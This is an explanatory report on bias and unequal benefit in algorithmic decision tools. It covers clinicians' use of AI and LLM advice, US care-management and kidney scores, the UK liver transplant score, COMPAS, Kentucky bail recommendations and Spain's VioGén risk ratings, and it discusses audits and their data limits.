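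Biased predictions did much more harm than good predictions helped, so a model can do more harm than good even if most of its predictions are good. Without explanations, the two effects cancel out when about 20% of predictions are biased (2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3)). With explanations, the figure is about 33%.

LLMs can justify an answer by citing sources, which might be easier to check than a heatmap. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions first alone and then with an LLM, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They also judged whether the LLM's cited sources supported its answer. When they had been wrong and the LLM was right, they adopted its answer 77% of the time if they thought a source supported it and 34% if they did not. But when they had been right and the LLM was wrong, the share who kept their own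 answer fell from 92% to 35% if they thought a source supported the LLM's answer.

Whether such a citation helps therefore depends on how often the model is right when it disagrees with the physician. Suppose there are 100 disagreements in which one of them is right, and that the model is right in 80 of them for one group of patients but only 40 for another. At the rates above, the physicians would end up with these results:

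| Group of patients | Correct answers with a supporting citation | Correct answers without one |
|---|---|---|
| Model right in 80 of 100 disagreements | 69 | 46 |
| Model right in 40 of 100 disagreements | 52 | 69 |

The same citations would help the first group and harm the second. The break-even point is about 57 disagreements in 100. This calculation assumes that the citations caused the change. The study can't establish this, because physicians who already found an answer convincing may have been more inclined to think a source supported it.

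### The same advice about different patients

People can also introduce bias by using fair advice unequally. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, showed 50 US physicians a video of an actor describing chest discomfort. Half saw a white man and half saw a Black woman, with both actors following the same script. The physicians answered four multiple-choice questions and could change each answer after seeing advice from GPT-4. The advice did not vary with the patient's race or sex.

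With the AI's help, the physicians' average accuracy rose from 47% to 65% for the white man and from 63% to 80% for the Black woman. Both groups of physicians improved about equally, so the gap between them remained. That gap favoured the Black woman, contrary to the finding of an earlier study with the same videos. Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have been more careful because a researcher was watching.

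The improvement was large partly because the physicians initially did so badly on one question, with only 12% choosing to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. GPT-4 also had an advantage, because it received a written description of a subtle change in the patient's heart tracing that the physicians had to spot for themselves. The study had no group that reconsidered its answers unaided, so it can't show how much a second look alone would have helped. With one case and 25 physicians per patient, it could also have missed a substantial difference in how much the two patients benefited.

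Even a fair risk score may lead judges to treat rich and poor defendants less equally. In an experiment published in 2020 by Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan, 340 US judges sentenced an invented defendant, described as either relatively affluent or relatively poor. Adding the same risk assessment made judges less likely to imprison the affluent defendant and more likely to imprison the poor one. Auditing the score would not have revealed this disparity, which came from how judges used the score.

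There is less evidence about lawyers and their clients. Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues reported in 2025 that AI tools helped law students complete realistic legal tasks faster and often better, but they did not test whether clients from different groups benefited equally. For self-represented litigants, the nearest evidence is Bean and colleagues' experiment. A tenant who doesn't mention when she received an eviction notice is in much the same position as a patient who doesn't mention that the headache was sudden. The tenant may be worse off, because a doctor can still examine the patient later, but the court may enter judgment before anyone asks her for the date.

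### How biased people are without AI

Biased advice sometimes replaces human judgment that was already biased. In 2000, Knox Todd and colleagues reported that 74% of white patients with broken arms or legs at an Atlanta emergency department received painkillers, compared with 57% of Black patients. The two groups' records mentioned pain about equally often.

False beliefs may contribute to such differences. In 2016, Kelly Hoffman and colleagues asked 222 white medical students and residents to rate how true statements about biological differences between Black and white people were, including the false claim that Black people have thicker skin. About half rated at least one of the false statements as possibly, probably or definitely true. Those who believed more of them rated a Black patient's pain lower than a white patient's and made less accurate treatment recommendations for the Black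 patient.

Disparities also appear outside pain treatment. *Artificial intelligence in cardiology* describes a study of 808 US women who were eligible for statins to treat cardiovascular disease. Black women had about half the odds of the comparison group of reporting that they took a statin (odds ratio 0.53). If 50% of the comparison group reported taking one, about 35% of Black women would have. Doctors' decisions may explain only part of this gap, since cost and patients' choices also affect who takes a medicine.

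These findings seem to conflict with those of Adam and colleagues and of Goh and colleagues, whose participants showed no bias against Black patients before they saw any advice. People may show less bias in an experiment than on a busy shift, especially if they suspect the study is about race. Some disparities in medical records also have causes other than the decisions these experiments tested, such as differences in patients' insurance or in the hospitals they go to. An experiment that finds no human bias may therefore make AI look more harmful by comparison than it would be in practice.

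### When a biased system is still an improvement

Suppose doctors miss 10% of emergencies in men and 20% in women. With a biased tool, they miss 6% in men and 14% in women. That is a 40% reduction for men but only 30% for women, so women's emergencies go from twice as likely to be missed as men's to 2.3 times as likely. But doctors also miss 60 fewer of every 1,000 emergencies in women, compared with 40 fewer in men. If a hospital rejected the tool because of its bias, both groups would be worse off, and women would lose more in absolute terms. The hospital would still have good reason to demand a tool that misses fewer emergencies in women.

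Training people better is an alternative, but it does not always work. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which medical students were trained in cognitive forcing, the practice of stopping to question a first diagnosis. The training did not reduce their errors.

A tool can also raise clinicians' average accuracy while lowering it for one group of patients. Suppose Jabbour and colleagues' biased model gave its misleading predictions only for patients aged 80 or over, who make up 10% of a hospital's cases, and worked normally for everyone else. If accuracy changed as much as it did in their experiment when the model gave no explanations, it would rise by 2.9 percentage points for younger patients and fall by 11.3 points for older ones. Overall accuracy would still rise by about 1.5 points, so a hospital that checked only the average would miss the harm to older patients.

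Testing the tool and the clinicians separately would not show how well they perform together, because people may ignore good advice or follow bad advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that in recent meta-analyses, clinicians with LLMs outperformed clinicians alone on several measures of diagnosis, but the benefit varied with the model and the type of case. It also describes a 2026 trial in which AI help improved physicians' diagnoses whether it came before or after their own opinion, but physicians with AI were not clearly better than the AI alone.

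A hospital therefore needs to compare how well its staff treat each group with and without the tool. If there are two groups of equal size, the trial needs about four times as many cases to estimate the difference in benefit between them as precisely as the average benefit, and more if one group is small.

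## Records from hospitals and transplant programmes

Hospitals rarely run trials large enough to compare a tool's benefit between groups, but their ordinary records can show which patients it has helped or passed over. The best-known example comes from care management programmes, which provide dedicated nurses and extra appointments to help people with complex illnesses avoid a crisis. Places are expensive, so US hospitals and insurers use software to choose the patients. They apply such tools to about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates.

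### A score that predicted cost

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one of the most widely used of these tools at a large academic hospital. The tool used a year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict what the patient's care would cost in the next year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost for the programme, and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

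Cost was an obvious stand-in for illness because sicker people generally need more care, insurers record every payment, and the programme was partly meant to save money. The Society of Actuaries also compared ten such tools by how well they predicted cost.

By that standard, the tool treated both races alike. Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients, and at the median score, care went on to cost nearly the same for Black patients ($5,147) as for White patients ($4,995). Health differed much more between Black and White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Diagnoses depend partly on how often someone sees a doctor, so the researchers also looked at test results. Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure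 and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

The reason was that hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. They had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, but had more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of it cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that problems with transport and childcare, distrust of doctors, and discrimination by doctors might.

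To estimate how many places Black patients had lost, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. But the simulation used the patients' actual later health, which no hospital knows in advance. A more realistic guide comes from three new models that the researchers trained, again without race, changing only what each one predicted.

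| What the model predicted | Share of all costs in its top 3% of patients | Share of all active chronic conditions in its top 3% | Black share of its top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. The patients selected this way accounted for more of the illness but less of the cost, so a hospital that cared only about its budget would have had a reason to keep predicting cost.

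Doctors did little to correct the score. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random among those with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference that could be due to chance according to the paper's test. Picking those with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have raised the figure to 26.9%. Enrolment also depended on administrative rules, such as which practice a patient attended, so doctors were not solely responsible.

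When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the developer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found the same bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the developer then tried a target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They hoped to include such improvements in a future version, but the paper does not show that hospitals received one. The study also did not measure what happened to the patients who missed a place.

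A counterfactual audit would have found no racial bias in this tool, because race was not one of its inputs. Changing a patient's race could not have changed the score, so the flip rate would have been zero.

### Five years of benefit from a liver

The UK's Transplant Benefit Score is the difference between a patient's predicted survival with and without a new liver, so it avoids the problem of using cost. However, it counts survival only over the next five years, a limit that proved very important. Before 2018, UK transplant units ranked patients by disease severity. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* describes a simulation in which ranking them by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and gained the most years of life. Since March 2018, most livers from brain-dead donors have gone to patients on a national list in order of their scores.

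The developers chose five years because they had no longer follow-up data readily available, according to Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*

In an invented example, a 65-year-old would live 9 months without a liver transplant and 12 years with one, while a 30-year-old would live 2.5 years without one and 30 years with one. Over their lifetimes, the older patient would gain about 11 years and the younger one more than 27. If only the next five years counted, and both patients would on average be alive for 4.4 of them after a transplant, the older patient would gain 3.65 years and the younger one 1.9, so the liver would go to the older patient.

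About 85% of recipients survive for five years, so predicted survival with a transplant is nearly the same for everyone. Narayanan and colleagues point out that the score therefore mostly measures how soon a patient would die without a transplant. They cite a 2024 study that confirmed this by modelling scores for patients from Scotland's liver transplant unit. The table gives the study's medians.

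| | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of disease (older UK formula) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted days alive without a transplant | 263 | 861 |
| Predicted days alive with a transplant | 1,599 | 1,573 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 1,317 | 706 |

The two groups were equally ill by the older formula, yet the older patients scored almost twice as high. The modelling suggests that patients under 45 could score high enough for priority, but that many younger patients needed very severe disease to do so. Some older patients could reach a score that would probably bring an offer while their disease was still too mild to qualify for a transplant. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, went further than the modelling supports in telling the *Financial Times* that no patient under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill.

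Whether this is unfair depends partly on whether younger patients really survive three times as long without a transplant. If they do, there is a case for treating the older patient first and giving the younger one a later liver. But the prediction is based on patients who were still waiting. If surgeons under the old system quickly gave livers to young patients who were deteriorating, those left on the list would have been healthier, and waiting would have looked safer than it was. According to the Scottish study, biases of this general kind and the short follow-up may have made the predictions less accurate.

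Waiting also causes harm that a survival estimate omits. According to the BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*, younger patients waited 156 days longer on average than those over 60. If "four times longer" means four times as long, the average waits were about 208 and 52 days. In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group warned that a five-year limit would underestimate the benefit to younger people and that long waits would harm their careers and family lives.

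NHS Blood and Transplant told the BBC that difficult decisions have to be made and that the system is saving lives. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) supports the claim about saving lives for the scheme's first two years, when deaths on the waiting list fell and survival after a transplant did not get worse. Death rates on the list also became about equal across ages, so the scheme is fairer than the old one if the aim is an equal chance of surviving the wait.

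Later figures are less clear. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (2025), 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list before the scheme began. Afterwards, the share varied by year from 6% to 12%. The pandemic disrupted part of this period. The scheme also replaced regional sharing of livers with national sharing, so comparing the figures from before and after cannot show how much the score itself contributed.

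Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023), in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, drew attention to a second fault in the score. Other things being equal, it implausibly predicted that patients with liver cancer would survive longer without a transplant than patients without cancer. For about three years, people with cancer rarely received a liver through the score. The developers had fitted separate formulas to the two groups, so the problem was not visible in either formula alone. NHS Blood and Transplant updated the estimates in October 2022 but kept the five-year limit.

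A review of the scheme has since recommended larger changes. *NLOS*, the patient charity PSC Support's response to a draft of the review in September 2025, lists several: no unadjusted use of age, a need-based score that could include quality of life, a calculator that shows people their priority, and a right of appeal. The charity represents people with a bile duct disease usually diagnosed in their twenties or thirties. It objected that some changes agreed earlier had gone unimplemented for more than five years.

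Until the new system works, PSC Support wants transplant centres to keep control of livers from donors who died after their hearts stopped. These livers account for about a quarter of transplants under the scheme, and doctors can use them to help patients whom the score disadvantages. In his *Medical Director Bulletin* for December 2025, Derek Manas of NHS Blood and Transplant announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe, a co-author of the 2023 letter about the implausible predictions, would help lead its implementation.

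### Race in kidney function estimates

The disadvantage in the liver score came from a time limit that few patients knew about, whereas US kidney medicine used race openly. Doctors use the level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. In the studies behind the formulas, Black participants had higher creatinine on average than others with the same measured kidney function. A widely used formula from 2009 therefore multiplied a Black patient's estimated kidney function by 1.159.

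The race adjustment delayed Black patients' access to transplants because US patients who are not yet on dialysis can start to build up waiting time only when their estimated kidney function falls to 20 or below. At an unadjusted estimate of 18, a White patient qualified, but the adjustment raised a Black patient's estimate to 20.9, so the Black patient had to wait until the unadjusted figure fell to 17.3. Leila Zelnick and colleagues followed 1,658 Black adults with kidney disease and reported in 2021 that, without the race adjustment, these patients would have reached the threshold a median of 1.9 years earlier.

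In 2022, the US transplant network barred hospitals from using race in estimates of kidney function to decide when a patient qualifies. In January 2023, the network gave hospitals a year to find Black patients on the list whom the old formula had delayed and to restore their lost waiting time. The Associated Press reported in 2024 that more than 14,300 people had gained an average of two years of waiting time, and that more than 2,800 of them had since received a transplant. Some of those 2,800 would have received a transplant without the correction. The correction did not increase the supply of kidneys, so it moved other patients back in the queue, though they owed their earlier places partly to the old formula. It could not help people who had already died or whose doctors had never referred them.

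Kidney function estimates still erred differently for Black patients and others after race was removed from the formula. When Lesley Inker and colleagues compared formulas with direct measurements in 2021, the old one overestimated kidney function by a median of 3.7 points in Black patients and 0.5 in others. Their new formula without race underestimated it by 3.6 points in Black patients and overestimated it by 3.9 in others. The difference between the two groups' median errors therefore grew from 3.2 points to 7.5 and changed direction.

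An estimate of kidney function that is too low helps a patient get a place on the transplant list. But doctors also use the estimate to set drug doses, and a low one could lead them to give too little of a medicine or withhold it. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, made the estimates more accurate and reduced the gap, which improved fairness more than either including race in the calculation or leaving it out.

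### Language models in clinics

Records of language models in use are newer and mostly concern average benefit. The study of AI Consult at Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi, described earlier, found that clinicians who had the tool made fewer diagnostic and treatment errors. But at first they left serious warnings unresolved about as often as clinicians without it, in roughly 35% to 40% of visits. Their rate fell to about 20% after managers began to coach staff and follow up on how they used the tool. A test of the model alone could not have revealed this drop, because the clinics had also changed how they managed staff. The result also suggests that patients could benefit unequally from the same software, regardless of any bias in its answers, if well-funded clinics coach their staff and poor ones don't.

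The main results from Nairobi are averages over all patients, so they do not show whether women and men, or adults and children, benefited equally.

In Google's 2026 clinic study, 98 patients described their problem to its medical chatbot, AMIE, before seeing a doctor. The chatbot's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases, though the doctors' treatment plans were more practical than the chatbot's. Supervisors watched the conversations and did not have to stop any. The study had no comparison group, and 98 patients are too few to show much about safety for any one group of patients. Even if nothing goes wrong in 98 conversations, the true rate of serious problems could be as high as 3%, and if 20 of the patients belong to a minority, the rate for that minority could be as high as 14%.

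There is even less evidence on AI that sorts requests to family doctors. *AI Triage in Primary Care* (Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of 22 studies, none of which used real patient data from routine general practice. Few studies of AI triage in any setting report results by age, ethnicity, language or income.

There should be enough patients to test whether an AI tool misses more emergencies in some groups than in others. Alamoudi and colleagues suggest that a gap of more than five percentage points between groups in the share of urgent cases caught could trigger a review. If a tool catches 90% of emergencies in one group and 85% in another, a study needs about 680 emergencies from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 1% of requests are emergencies, that means 68,000 requests per group. Patients in England sent 8.3 million online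 requests to their practices in October 2025, so a group that made 5% of them would have sent about 415,000 that month, six times the number needed. Many of those requests did not go through AI, and someone would have to find out what happened to each patient afterwards, but a health service that already holds records of both requests and outcomes could do this.

### Who found the biases

The developer of the care management tool had data on millions of patients and confirmed the bias after outsiders pointed it out. Apparently it had not looked for the bias earlier, because the industry's usual check compared predicted costs with actual costs, and the tool passed. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing the tool's scores with how ill patients were, which they could do only because they had both the scores and the medical records. Most researchers don't have this access for commercial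 software.

Secrecy is only part of the explanation. The patient group that warned about the liver score in 2015 needed only a description of the proposal. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient whose case the *Financial Times* reported, learned how strongly age affected the score from an online calculator that a surgeon had built. The race term in kidney formulas had been public since 1999. In both cases, records later showed how large the effect was, but anyone could have found the cause without them. The people who run a system tend to judge it by the goal they chose, such as fewer deaths on a waiting list, while patients who lose out have a reason to question that goal.

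The published cases may also overstate how often outsiders discover bias. A developer that finds a bias before release can fix it without telling anyone, whereas researchers who find one in a system already in use will usually publish it.

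## Records from courts and police

Outsiders also started the best-known dispute about risk scores used in court. The news organisation ProPublica used a public records request to obtain the COMPAS scores of 18,610 people from the sheriff of Broward County, Florida. The county used the scores mainly to decide whether to release a defendant before trial. COMPAS rates the risk of reoffending from 1 to 10 and labels scores of 1 to 4 as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

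### Two readings of the same COMPAS data

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters matched the algorithm's scores with court and jail records. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending and combined medium and high scores into one group. The table gives their counts.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |
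| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| No new arrest, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |

ProPublica grouped defendants by whether they were arrested again after being scored. Among those with no new arrest, 45% of Black defendants had a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those with a new arrest, 48% of white defendants had a low score, compared with 28% of Black defendants.

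Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that the score was equally predictive for both races. Among defendants with a medium or high score, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again, so a judge could draw roughly the same conclusion from such a score about a defendant of either race.

Both sets of percentages come from the same eight numbers. They can differ because 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants had a new arrest, and unequal base rates make some inequality in errors unavoidable. If a medium or high score had meant the same 63% risk for white defendants as for Black defendants, and COMPAS had missed the same 28% of their new arrests, Chouldechova's formula shows that the false positive rate for white defendants would still have been only 27%. The base rates alone account for about 17 of the 21 percentage points between the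 two groups' false positive rates. That doesn't make the gap harmless, because a Black defendant with no later arrest was still nearly twice as likely as a white one to have a medium or high score.

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica's data also included too many people with a new arrest, because ProPublica had applied its two-year cutoff incorrectly. This hardly affects the false positive and false negative rates, or the racial gap in them, since each rate is a share of people with the same outcome. But it makes a medium or high score look like a better predictor, and so a stronger reason to detain someone, than it was. If three in ten of the people with a new arrest did not belong in the data, the share of people with medium or high scores who had a new arrest would fall from 63% to 54% for Black defendants and from 59% to 50% for white defendants.

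A more doubtful ProPublica finding is that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score, even after allowing for age, sex, earlier crimes and later arrests. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* describes an attempt to reconstruct parts of the secret formula from public data. The results suggest that the score depends on age in a more complicated way than the developer had described, and does not necessarily depend on race once this is taken into account. If Black defendants were younger on average, a crude adjustment for age could make an effect of age look like an effect of race. The analysis also suggests that COMPAS scores may often be miscalculated, which a defendant can hardly prove without knowing the formula.

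In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported in *Science Advances* that people recruited online predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS. The developer, by then called equivant, objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the study was wrong to say the risk formula used 137 inputs. It said most of these measure a defendant's needs and play no part in the risk score. The correction doesn't help the company much, because it is less surprising that untrained people could match a simpler formula.

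The argument about race drew attention away from a clearer fault, which was that the score overstated women's risk relative to men's. Among defendants with a high score, ProPublica estimated that 61.2% of men but only 47.5% of women reoffended within two years. The score therefore failed Northpointe's own test when applied to women. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

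### What Kentucky judges did with risk scores

A score affects a defendant's liberty only through how the judge uses it, which ProPublica's error rates don't measure. Kentucky provides better evidence because the state changed its advice to judges while the scores stayed the same.

*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the twelve-question score sheet that Kentucky used from March 2011 to July 2013. A new charge while another case is pending adds 7 points, and a prior felony conviction adds 1. Poverty can raise the score directly, because a defendant who cannot show a local address and a year's residence in the area gets 2 points, and one without verified means of support gets 1. Totals of 0 to 5 count as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. A court employee told the judge the risk level, but not the score, in a phone call that lasted a few minutes.

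In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges not make defendants pay money bail to leave jail when the risk was low or moderate. About 90% of cases qualified. Just before the law, judges had set no money bail in only 32% of these cases. Judges could still reject the recommendation in just a few words, according to Albright's presentation of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*.

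Albright (2024), in a draft, compared these cases with high-risk cases, for which the law made no recommendation. The share without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, or roughly half. Some of this increase may have come from judges who began to look at the risk level only because the law now required it. Albright (2025), in a revised version, estimated that judges had already considered the risk level in about 80% of cases. After accounting for the other cases, the recommendation itself still increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases just below the high-risk cutoff.

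The clearest test used minor charges against people with no risk factors. Judges had little need of software to recognize these defendants as low risk, yet the share without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 66%. Albright attributes this to a change in who would be blamed for a bad release. When a released defendant commits a crime, the judge's mistake is visible, but no one can observe whether a detained defendant would have behaved well if released. After June 2011, judges could blame the legislature if they released the wrong person.

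Even so, the median Kentucky judge overruled the recommendation about two thirds of the time, according to a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018). Megan Stevenson, who first studied the reform, found that it led to only a small increase in releases, which faded as judges returned to their old habits. Bail decisions can change more than releases do, partly because some defendants would have paid bail and left jail anyway.

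The recommendation also helped white defendants more. Before the law took effect, judges set no money bail for 31% of white defendants and 30% of Black defendants. In the 2024 draft, the recommendation raised this rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants with low or moderate scores and by 9.4 points for Black defendants with such scores. If judges had always followed the recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail, because their scores were higher on average, but the actual gap was 9.3 points.

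Most of the difference arose between judges. When Albright allowed each judge to respond differently to the law, the racial difference in its effect shrank by three quarters and was no longer statistically significant. In over half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5% of defendants are Black, while in a handful more than 30% are. For every 10-point increase in a judge's share of Black defendants, the judge's response to the recommendation was about 4 points weaker. These judges may also have faced tougher elections or had more experience, so the pattern doesn't prove that they were prejudiced. The 2025 version leaves out the racial analysis, but Stevenson had found a similar pattern in releases.

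### Spain's ratings of women in danger

The danger for a defendant in the United States is usually a risk score that is too high, while for a Spanish woman who reports her partner it is one that is too low. Spain's Interior Ministry launched its VioGén system in July 2007, according to the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), which sets out the current police protocol. The system combines information from police, courts and prisons, according to the official gazette, the Boletín Oficial del Estado (2025).

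When a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, an officer fills in a questionnaire, and software turns the answers into a risk level. The 35 items in the 2019 version covered the latest assault (such as whether the man had used a weapon), his past behaviour (such as jealousy and control) and the woman's circumstances (such as illness or a lack of family support). A second form updates the rating later. Until 2025 there were five risk levels. The table lists the main protection at each level and the reassessment intervals given by Martínez Garay, García Ortiz and colleagues.

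| Level | Longest time until reassessment | Main police protection |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 90 days | Information and basic assistance |
| Low | 60 days | Occasional contact, often by phone |
| Medium | 30 days | Occasional patrols near home and work |
| High | 7 days | Frequent patrols, checks on the man's movements |
| Extreme | 3 days | Permanent protection |

The measures at each level are compulsory, so the rating largely determines which measures a woman receives. The *Guía de procedimiento de la valoración policial del riesgo 2020* (2020), a police manual from the Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios, describes the rating as an estimate of probability that helps a professional decide. But officers kept the automatic rating 95% of the time, according to the Berkeley Journal of Criminal Law.

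That figure suggests automation bias but does not prove it, because officers may have independently agreed with the ratings they accepted. The contrast with Kentucky is still striking, because overruling was just as easy there. Incentives may explain part of the difference. A Kentucky judge who followed the recommendation risked a visible mistake. A Spanish officer who raises a rating creates more work for colleagues, and one who accepts it can blame the software if the woman is attacked.

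A New York Times investigation, republished as The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), reported that since 2007, partners or former partners had killed at least 247 women whom VioGén had assessed. In a judicial review of 98 such killings, 55 of the women had been rated at negligible or low risk. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 747* records that Lobna Hemid's husband murdered her after she was rated at low risk.

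The system separates more dangerous cases from less dangerous ones, although 55 of the 98 women killed were in the low-risk groups, which get the least protection. Of Spain's 92,000 active cases, 83% were rated as low risk. If the ratings were unrelated to the danger of murder, about 81 of the 98 women would have had low ones. Relative to the number of cases, killings were therefore nearly four times as frequent among women with higher ratings, even though those women had more protection. The comparison is rough, because the killings date from 2010 to 2022 and the share of low ratings from 2024.

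The Interior Ministry defended VioGén by saying that it has reduced violence and that killings are too rare to predict accurately. The second argument has some merit. Suppose that 100 out of 300,000 cases end in a killing, and that a formula identifies 80 of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Police would have to guard about 30,000 women to protect those 80. Nonlethal repeat violence is more common. According to ministry figures in The Star, 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk reported being harmed again. If these rates apply to the roughly 76,000 active cases with those ratings, about 6,000 to 11,000 of them will involve new harm.

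A higher rating does not guarantee a woman's safety either. The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* describes a mother of four who died in a fire three weeks later, after her former partner allegedly used his key to enter her home. The medium rating allowed police to wait 30 days before reassessing her. The rating may also miss danger to other people. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* describes a woman whose case police had rated low risk seven months before the father of her two daughters killed them. AlgorithmWatch nonetheless considers the system's overall performance reasonable and reports that almost nobody thinks women would be safer without it. Critics point out, among other flaws, that few officers have training in gender-based violence.

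Outside researchers have had little chance to check the system. In 2018 the auditing organisation Eticas offered to examine it confidentially and free of charge, but the ministry did not approve the proposal, according to a BBC report republished by the Alliance for HOPE. Eticas instead interviewed survivors and used public records, including those of 71 murdered women who had previously reported abuse. Researchers can use records of murders to find cases where the system rated the risk too low, but they would also need the ratings of women who survived to work out how often it errs.

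There is even less evidence on which women VioGén underrates. It could be especially likely to underrate migrant women if they answer the questions through an interpreter or leave out threats because they fear deportation, but testing this would require both ratings and outcomes by nationality. Police in the Basque Country use a different questionnaire, which counts the foreign origin of the man or the woman as a sign of danger. This may bring a migrant woman more protection, but it also rates a migrant man as more dangerous than a Spaniard who did the same thing. AlgorithmWatch's *Basque Country* says the tool's accuracy is unclear and the tool leaves much to the officer's personal opinion.

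Some groups are also too small for murders to show a pattern. El Periódico de Ceuta reported in *Incremento en la protección policial a madres víctimas de violencia de género* that police were monitoring 101,962 cases in 2024, of which 2,422 involved women over 65. If one case in 3,000 ended in a killing, about one of these older women would be killed, so researchers would have to compare less extreme harm instead.

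The government introduced a new version of the system, VioGén 2, in October 2024 and announced a major overhaul in January 2025, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). New police rules took effect on 1 July 2025, according to Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy's *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (2025). They abolished the negligible risk level, and the ministry's *Datos Estadísticos Sistema VioGén* (2025), published that autumn, lists only low, medium, high and extreme.

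Women who would once have been rated at negligible risk should now get at least the protection of the low level. But the change will make the low level look safer. If the two old groups were equally large and their rates of repeat harm stayed at 8% and 14%, the new low level would have a rate of 11%. The ministry could then report a fall from 14% to 11% even though the women's risk had not changed.

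### Outcomes that the decision itself changes

COMPAS, the Kentucky score and VioGén all predict events that the authorities may prevent or fail to record. ProPublica tested COMPAS against arrests, which depend on policing as well as on crime. In its data, Black defendants were arrested again at 1.3 times the rate of white defendants. If police were 30% more likely to catch a Black reoffender than a white one, the two groups would have reoffended at the same rate. Some white defendants whom ProPublica counted as wrongly flagged would then have reoffended without being caught.

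VioGén has a similar problem, because its records of repeat harm depend on women reporting it. If a woman stopped going to the police after a low rating, that rating would be counted as correct even if she was attacked again. If migrant women report new attacks less often, their low ratings will look more accurate than other women's. Killings are much harder to miss, so they are the most reliable outcome to study, even though there are few of them.

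Protection distorts the records in another way. Suppose women with a high rating would face a 40% risk of another attack if police did nothing, and frequent patrols reduce it to 14%, the rate reported for women with a low rating. The records would show the same rate of violence in both groups, so the ratings would seem useless. A developer who refitted the formula to these records would conclude that the warning signs in the high-risk cases did not predict violence. The new version would give similar women lower ratings, and police would withdraw the patrols that had reduced the risk. The figures for women with low ratings are easier to interpret, because those women received little protection that could have lowered the number of attacks.

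Detention can bias the results in either direction. Someone in jail can't commit a burglary, so a high score followed by months in custody may look like a false alarm. ProPublica left time behind bars out of part of its analysis for this reason. But people can lose their jobs after even a few days in jail, as McKay points out, and this could lead some to reoffend after their release. Their high scores would then look correct partly because of the detention.

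A change of policy can help show what detained people would have done if released. Kentucky began to release people arrested for minor offences automatically, without bail, so judges no longer chose which of them to hold. In *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, Albright (2025) found that this cut their total time in detention by 43%. The share of people who missed a court hearing rose by 3.3 percentage points. The share arrested again before trial rose by 0.7 points, which could be due to chance. The result suggests that much of the earlier detention had prevented little crime, but it applies only to minor offences.

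Spain could compare women whose scores fell just below the cutoff for a medium rating with those just above it, much as Albright compared defendants on either side of Kentucky's high-risk cutoff. The two groups would face almost the same danger but receive different protection, so a difference in later attacks would show how much the extra protection helps. This would avoid an experiment that withdrew protection from women in danger, which would be unethical. Researchers would need the numerical scores behind the ratings. If they also had the women's nationality and age, they could check whether the protection works equally well for women of different nationalities and ages.

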